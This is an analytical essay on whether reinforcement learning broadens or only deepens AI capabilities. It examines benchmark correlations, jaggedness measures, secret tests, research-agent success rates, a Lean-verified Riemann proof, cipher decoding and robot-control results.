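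A share of 64% could easily arise by chance. Krakauer shuffled the scores within each test thousands of times, which removes any real connection between them. With the seven models of the third period, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models it would reach 64% more often, so the last row is compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none.

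The share had already fallen from 92% to 80% before the last period, which was nearly half of the total fall. On a set of five tests that also included graduate-level science, it fell from 92% to 77% over the same two periods, with seven models in each. Reasoning models can't have caused this early fall, because o1 came out only at the end of the third period. Krakauer attributes it to companies adopting different designs and tuning some models for code. With so few models, a different set of releases could have given a noticeably different result.

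When Krakauer combined all periods and added models in order of release, the first component's share never fell below 90%, and it ended at 93%. Early models dominate that calculation because they did much worse than later ones on everything. Krakauer therefore also removed the average improvement over time from each test. On the five tests, this lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%, but all the correlations stayed positive. A model that scored above the trend for its release date in one subject usually did so in the others too.

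Krakauer also reports that most correlations turn negative once the general factor is removed, and concludes that models gain in some skills at the expense of others. But the negative average is not evidence of a trade-off, because the arithmetic alone would produce it. If the general factor weights five tests about equally, the remainders for each model must add up to roughly zero, so a positive remainder on one test has to be offset by negative ones on others. This produces an average correlation of about −1/4, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pattern among the remainders may still be informative. For example, competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did school mathematics and Python.

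### Other reasons for scores to rise or separate

Release dates alone can create a correlation. In the invented table, mathematics and programming have a correlation of 0.92 across all four models. But in both the 2023 pair and the 2025 pair, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at programming, so the high correlation comes entirely from the gap between the years. In a real example from Epoch AI, METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests.

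Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor in open models' scores on a public leaderboard largely reflected their number of weights. If a collection includes both very small and very large models, most of the variation in scores will come from size, and the general factor will look strong whatever effect RL has.

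*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of size and post-training in data on more than 4,000 open models. In its analysis, a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on a general ability and on an ability specific to the question's benchmark. A tenfold increase in weights raised the general ability by 1.05 on the statistical model's scale, a very stable result, but had almost no effect on the ability specific to following exact instructions. Submissions that used a chat template, usually a sign of instruction tuning, were 1.82 higher on that specific ability and 0.22 lower on the general one.

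That resembles the contrast Ord draws between broad gains from pre-training and narrow gains from later training. But the leaderboard's categories don't single out RL on checkable answers, and many entries were variations on a few base models. People also choose which models to tune and submit, so the differences between categories may not be effects of training.

Saturation can make benchmark scores less correlated even if the underlying skills still rise together. Once the best models all score between 95% and 98% on school mathematics, their ranking depends on a few questions, some of which have wrong answers in the key. The correlation with any harder test then drops towards zero. By late 2024 several benchmarks in Krakauer's analysis had this problem, which could explain some of the fall in the last period.

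Developers' choices of what to train for can raise or lower the correlations between benchmark scores. Scores on well-known tests will rise together if every company prepares its models for them, but if one company prepares for a test and another doesn't, the order of their models will change for reasons that have little to do with ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked the same models quite differently. The two rankings agreed much better after each model was briefly trained on the task by RL before the test, which shows that some of the disagreement had come from how familiar each model was with the form of the questions.

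No statistical correction can account for work that has no benchmark. These studies measure only skills that somebody thought worth testing, and companies tend to train for the same skills. If RL improved all of those skills and nothing else, the general factor would remain just as strong.

### Four skills instead of one

A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model four ability scores instead of a single number. Benchmarks draw on the four abilities in different proportions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Judging by the benchmarks that depend mostly on one ability, the four appear to be solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks as an agent, and answering older kinds of exam question. The extension predicts missing benchmark scores better than the original index.

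The extended index includes people as well as models, from average adults to committees of experts, and people have a very different pattern of strengths. Most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science, while many models do well on the science and poorly on the puzzles. No single scale can fit both, so some of the extra dimensions describe the difference between people and machines. The extra dimensions therefore don't show that models' skills have separated into four groups since RL took over.

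The data are also very thin, with only 6% of the possible scores available. The calculation gave a single set of abilities only after the researchers added assumptions. They assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last in all four abilities, though the data could outweigh this second assumption. Nobody has run the older exam questions on the newest models, so the estimates of those models' ability on such questions rest mainly on the assumption that new models improve. For that ability, the broad improvement that Ord questions is partly built into the index.

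### Measuring how uneven a model is

Researchers call a model jagged if it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder. Jaggedness is different from a low correlation between test scores across models. If every new model gained 10 points in mathematics and 1 point in law, the two scores would be perfectly correlated, even as the gap between them grew with each release.

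Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. For each task i, they compare the model's score x with the average μ and standard deviation σ of human scores:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

They cap z at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result can't outweigh the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these capped values across tasks. A model with the same z on every task, whether above or below people, has a J of 0.

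Their worked example uses two of Google's models and only two tasks, the AIME mathematics contest and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI.

| Model | Mathematics, z | Visual puzzles, z | Jaggedness, J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model was better at both and less jagged, because it improved more at the puzzles, where the older model had been weak. Morris, Altman and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and two famous benchmarks can't show whether models are becoming less jagged in general. They suggest that more pre-training may make a model less jagged and that RLVR may make it more jagged, but they didn't test either idea.

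The cap also makes J a poor measure of depth. Once a model is three standard deviations above people in mathematics, further progress there doesn't change J, however far the model's other skills lag behind. A more useful test for Ord's question would leave out the cap and compare scores on two groups of tasks: those that developers are known to train on and those that they probably don't.

### A test that nobody can prepare for

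Burnham suggests telling the deep world from the contingent one by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, that models haven't seen in training, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. If they do, some of the improvement on ordinary benchmarks must have carried over. If they stay flat while the general index climbs, developers have probably been improving models one subject at a time.

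Even if a benchmark's questions are new, a company can train its models on the skill they test. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 program-generated positions that appear nowhere else, so a model can't have memorised the answers, but a company could still train its models on chess. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) prevents this by using a variant of a different well-known game and keeping its identity secret. Epoch AI doesn't publish the positions, the prompts or the models' answers.

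Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved on the secret game, although it seems unlikely that anyone post-trained them on it. This is evidence against the most extreme contingent world, in which nothing improves without direct work. Models have also improved at Earthborne Rangers, a long and complicated board game, though this result is less clear-cut because the game isn't secret. Epoch AI reports that the best models have scored above the median human player on average since the release of GPT-6 Astra.

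How much a score improves is more informative than whether it improves at all. Suppose an untargeted test has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.06, estimated from models released before o1. By the index's formula, a model with an index of 130 should score 29% and a model with an index of 150 should score 57%. A developer then raises a model from 130 to 150, mostly by RL on other tasks. A score near 57% would mean that the gains were as general as those of earlier models, and a score near 29% would mean that none of them carried over. At 43%, about half would have. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models from before o1, defines the 130 mark, so the upper part of that curve would be an extrapolation.)

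Comparing two similar tests would avoid this problem. Epoch AI built the secret-game puzzles in much the same way as the chess puzzles, and chess is an obvious skill to train. If models improved much faster at chess, that would suggest direct training. Similar improvement at both would be better evidence of transfer, if the two tests had equal room for improvement.

Even with a clear result, outsiders couldn't tell whether pre-training or RL had raised a released model's score on a secret test, though a company could find out by testing its own model before and after RL. Game puzzles also have a single best move and reward careful searching, much like the mathematics and programming that models already practise, so success at them is weaker evidence of ability in work such as advising a tenant in a dispute with a landlord. A secret test of that kind of work would provide better evidence,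 but it would need knowledgeable people to judge the answers and enough cases that luck on a few didn't decide the result.

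## What released models show about trained and untrained skills

Since late 2024, released models have improved fastest at mathematics and programming, where developers have used the most RL. They have also become good at a few things that nobody is known to have trained them to do, such as steering robots. The companies that make the best models publish too little about their training to show what caused either change, but Ord and Amodei each still have to explain part of this record.

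### Faster progress, with one exception

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's estimates of the length of task that models can complete, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, the test of machine-learning programming. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the METR estimates, so that a constant doubling time would appear as a straight line.

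Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so the researchers judged the curves by their prediction errors instead. They fitted each curve to the earliest models only, used it to predict results over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated this.

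Separate lines for reasoning models and the rest gave the best predictions on the general index, task length and mathematics. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. Several other accelerating curves predicted about as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the results best, with no sign of a speed-up. Epoch AI offers two explanations. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent RL has not focused on those conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in slope would be hard to detect.

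If WeirdML's unusual conditions explain why progress on it did not accelerate, the gains from RL are narrower than the usual contrast between checkable and uncheckable work implies. WeirdML is a programming test that a computer can mark, so by that contrast it should have benefited. Progress would have accelerated in programming with tools and many tries, but not in programming without them. The shortage of early data could explain the result equally well, though. WeirdML scores also kept rising at the old rate. If RL had not helped this skill at all, they would have stopped rising, unless better pre-training was still improving them.

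Epoch AI warns that its other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, so progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check. The study also can't isolate the effect of RL, because developers began using more of it, letting models reason at length, and spending more computing power on each answer, all within a few months.

### Whether all skills follow one curve

Anthropic made a broader claim in *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report on how much AI is speeding up its own development. It says that every capability the company can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including softer ones such as code quality.

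| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software task a model can complete | 4 minutes (March 2024) | 12 hours (2026) |
| Reproducing published research (CORE-Bench) | About 20% (2024) | Near the maximum, 15 months later |
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | 3 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |
| Success on open-ended coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
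| Suggesting a better next step than a researcher took | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

The last two rows matter most here, because no simple program can check them. Another copy of Claude judged both. For the research steps, Anthropic compared the models' suggestions with people's choices at 129 moments, all picked because the person had chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are getting better at spotting mistakes in research, but the 64% doesn't show that they have better judgement than the researchers.

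Every row also concerns software or AI research. That focus is reasonable in a report on AI development, but it leaves out teaching, medical advice and most other work. Anthropic says in the report that large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue.

Ord disputed the single curve in June 2026, replying that skills without an automatic check have improved less and may level off lower. The part about levelling off is very hard to test early. Suppose two skills both grow along S-shaped curves,

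score = K / (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, t is time and t₀ is the time at which the score reaches half its ceiling. One invented skill has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 60, with t₀ set to 5 and 4.49 so that they start out together.

| Time | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100 | 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 95 |
| Ceiling of 60 | 5 | 11 | 23 | 37 | 49 | 58 |

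Up to time 3 the scores are within a point of each other, and ordinary noise would hide the difference. A skill can therefore follow the same curve as another for years and still level off far below it, so Ord can't identify a lower ceiling until models get close to it.

Anthropic concedes that judgement might not come from more computing power and data. It also suggests, more hopefully, that "research taste" is one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving riddles. But Google's PaLM could already explain jokes in 2022, when pre-training was driving progress. Those precedents show that pre-training could bring unexpected skills, which Ord accepts, but they are little evidence about RL.

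### Putting a number on spillover

On a sceptical reading, models in 2025 got much better at what developers had optimised, such as coding and reading images, but not hugely better at everything else. One guess is that the spillover from checkable to uncheckable tasks is below 10%, where 100% would mean that both improve in proportion. At that rate, if training added 40 points on checkable tasks, uncheckable tasks would gain less than 4.

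A more optimistic guess is that indirect practice takes three to ten times as many training tasks as direct practice to reach the same level. This guess was about closely related skills, such as using olympiad problems to teach a model to judge which of two proofs is clearer. If returns diminish, practice that is a tenth as efficient can produce much more than 10% spillover. Suppose each tenfold increase in training tasks, starting from one task, adds 10 points. A thousand direct tasks then add 30 points. At a tenth of the efficiency, a thousand indirect tasks are equivalent to a hundred direct ones and add 20 points, which is 67% spillover. Spillover would fall below 10% only if the thousand indirect tasks were equivalent to fewer than two direct ones, making them more than 500 times less efficient.

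Nobody outside the companies can calculate how much training improves untrained skills, because that requires knowing which tasks a model trained on. Claude's progress at Pokémon looks like spillover from other training, and according to the Twitch channel that shows the games, Claude never trained on any of them. Developers have made no such statement about most famous tests, and a sceptic can reasonably assume that they have trained models for those tests.

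### Uneven success within one job

OpenAI has measured how well its agents do the different parts of an AI researcher's work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The figures below come partly from that report and partly from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of it.

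| Kind of task | Agents' success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models | 25% |

The two kinds of task that involve the most building are at the bottom, though code-writing should be near the top if RL simply made agents good at the subjects it covers. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives results for broader categories that show a similar pattern, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. Programming tasks evidently vary widely in difficulty. Code that serves models has to run fast and reliably across many machines, which is harder to check than whether a function returns the right number.

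These figures depend on which tasks researchers delegate as well as on the model's ability. The average success rate is 52% if they give agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks, but it rises to 65.5% with no improvement in the model if they give three monitoring tasks for every serving task. OpenAI acknowledges that such changes may explain part of the rise since March.

The 29% for building environments is relevant to Amodei's argument because broad RL needs a great many environments. Agents that could build them reliably would make it much easier to provide a wide variety, but for now OpenAI's agents fail at most of the environment-building tasks that researchers give them.

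There is a small sign that models are getting better at producing research ideas, which can't be checked automatically. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. The post-training and safety researchers still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are a few recollections about two models, so they can't establish a trend.

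Users have also noticed a different kind of unevenness. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but very unwise, able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making the new models nice to work with. That fits Ord's picture of depth without breadth. But Mowshowitz had thought such problems were over, which suggests that this model is worse in this respect than its predecessors. A faulty training run could explain that decline as well as a general limit on RL could.

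### The Riemann hypothesis

The deepest result so far is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes how he found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein also checked and confirmed a 76,000-line version, as described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

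RLVR began with mathematics, and Lean can check proofs more reliably than almost any other kind of work can be checked. The proof therefore shows how deep a trained skill can go, which Ord never doubted, but it doesn't test breadth.

The proof is harder to reconcile with the view that RL only makes existing abilities reliable. No text contained it, so the model can't have learned it in pre-training. Each step may have been of a familiar kind, and RL may only have made the model reliable enough to chain a vast number of them, but in practice that amounts to a new ability, as in the chess experiments. It is unclear how much of that ability to credit to RL. The model also needed extensive knowledge of number theory, most of which presumably came from pre-training, and Alpöge guided the approach until the model pulled ahead near the end.

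### Old ciphers

In the autumn of 2026, amateurs began using general-purpose models to solve historical ciphers that had been too hard or too dull for everyone else. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. People have used AI to crack most of them since mid-September, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

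Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, giving it one prompt and a low-resolution scan. The letter had about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds. Common letters of the alphabet had several interchangeable signs, so counting the most frequent signs would not reveal the code. The model transcribed the signs, searched the web and found a partial key that a historian had catalogued, possibly under the wrong general's name. The key gave the meaning of 33 signs, which covered about a third of the text. Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026) explains that the model then helped build a computer program to work out the rest. The widely quoted six hours is the model's running time, and Church's own part took a few evenings.

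OpenAI hasn't said whether it trains models on ciphers, though its 2024 announcement of o1 included a worked example of decoding one. It does train them to browse the web and write software, and both skills were essential here. The model probably learned French in pre-training. Church thinks professional cryptographers could easily have broken the code if they had found the time, and that AI mainly adds persistence. Long RL runs on agent tasks are a plausible source of that persistence, because a model that gives up early gets no reward.

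This looks like real transfer, with the model combining trained skills on a task it probably had little or no training on. But ciphers are also close to ideal for a model trained on checkable answers, because a wrong key produces gibberish. Church called the solution "mechanically testable". Success with ciphers is therefore poor evidence that the model would do well at giving advice or writing essays, where it gets no such clear sign of a mistake.

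### Steering robots

Controlling a robot is much further from what people expected of a language model. Phillip Isola of MIT writes in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) that researchers had thought these models were too slow for the physical world, had poor spatial intelligence and understood too little about cause and effect. In September, Isola thought these limitations were starting to "melt away".

Two months earlier, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had tested general-purpose models for Anthropic in *Claude plays robotics*, connecting them to systems ranging from a simulated pendulum to a real four-legged robot. When models had to direct a robot arm themselves, the best one finished only 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Models did far better when they could write a program or supervise a separate controller already trained for the robot.

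One of the study's tests was a newly invented pinball game that no model had seen. On this game and the pendulum, newer and older models mostly did about equally well on the first attempt, but the newer ones did better on later attempts because they learned more from what had gone wrong. Adjusting after a failure is a general habit that could carry over from RL on other tasks, although Berman and colleagues didn't test where it came from.

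OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and it was much better at robot tasks. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* cites a test by Robocurve, an independent evaluator, in which Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded at placing a block in a bowl 5% of the time and Astra 95%. In an Nvidia simulation described in unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time without fine-tuning on robot data. The best specialised model on the leaderboard had 51.0%, though Nvidia hadn't run that model itself. Each of Astra's successes used about 31 million tokens and cost $36.

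In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine language models on controlling a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks. Its overall score, which includes partial credit, was 71.0, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra. The models had five practice runs at each task before facing new scenes. They wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced, so the result depends in large part on programming, which is a trained skill. None of the models got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they racked five dishes.

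Other tests also show that models are better at reasoning than at handling objects. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a test in which Astra briefly ranked first. Astra did very well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. It would have lost the lead if the test had included a few more precision tasks. Models did worse in Robots' Last Exam, which used the same nine-model format and is described in Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. With a simulated robot body, no model completed any of 16 full jobs, such as preparing a drink. With free-floating grippers in place of a body, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16, and it completed 46 of 80 isolated steps.

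It is uncertain whether anyone trained these models for robots. Berman and colleagues describe a chat model with no robotics training, and Understanding Robots judges that some of Astra's demonstrations "almost certainly" had no counterpart in its training data. But when OpenAI launched Astra, it showed 3D models that Astra had made of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. If developers had trained Astra to build such 3D models, some of the spatial skill needed for robots could have come from that training. That would still be transfer, but from a task more similar to robotics than mathematics is.

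### Whether surprises have become rarer

Ord predicted that unexpected abilities would become less common as RL grew. The proof is not a counterexample, because mathematics was an obvious target. Breaking ciphers is a doubtful counterexample, because researchers were already building AI systems to do it. Robot control was a clear surprise, even to the developer. According to unwire.hk, OpenAI's researchers began 2026 expecting video models to be the best basis for robotics. When general models turned out to work, the company closed its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its work on general models and applications.

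Robot control is only one case, though, and nobody has consistently counted unexpected abilities across model generations. The closest figure is the 42 BIG-bench tasks at which PaLM was the first model to succeed in a 2022 comparison. There is no equivalent figure for GPT-6 Astra. People also test new models far more widely than they tested GPT-3, so they will find a larger share of any unexpected abilities.

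The kind of surprise may be more informative than the number of surprises. Astra's skill with robots depends on seeing, planning, writing code and correcting mistakes, and the ciphers required much the same skills. These are ways of using knowledge, whereas the surprises of the GPT-3 era more often involved having it, such as knowing a language or a body of trivia. Ord's information argument is strongest as a reason to expect fewer surprises of the older kind, and none of these cases is evidence against that.

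### What deserves the credit

All these comparisons are between one company's new model and an older one, and a new model usually differs in many ways at once. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in pre-training, RL and alignment. The model's system card lists alignment changes ranging from the choice of pre-training data to the grading of answers in RL. If Astra's pre-training included more video or more engineering drawings, its skill with robots might owe little to RL, but OpenAI hasn't published enough information to tell.

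Some gains come from the software used with a model, not from training. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple games it has never seen, without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the standard rules and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. In a Robocurve experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, better control software raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, with no change to the model.

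OpenAI's first reasoning models allow a cleaner comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reports that o1, o3 and o4-mini were built on GPT-4o. If so, most of the difference between GPT-4o and o1 should come from RL and the longer reasoning that RL makes useful, with little from extra pre-training. The scores come from several OpenAI tables, so small differences between them mean little.

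| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Share of GPT-4o's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 74.4% | 72% |
| Exam questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 87.7% | 34% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 47% | 14% |

Mathematics, the subject closest to the training, improved by far the most. Measured by the share of errors removed, multilingual exams improved nearly half as much as mathematics, and factual recall about a fifth as much. Both ratios are well above the sceptical guess of under 10%, but that guess was about work that no program can check, and all three of these tests have answer keys.
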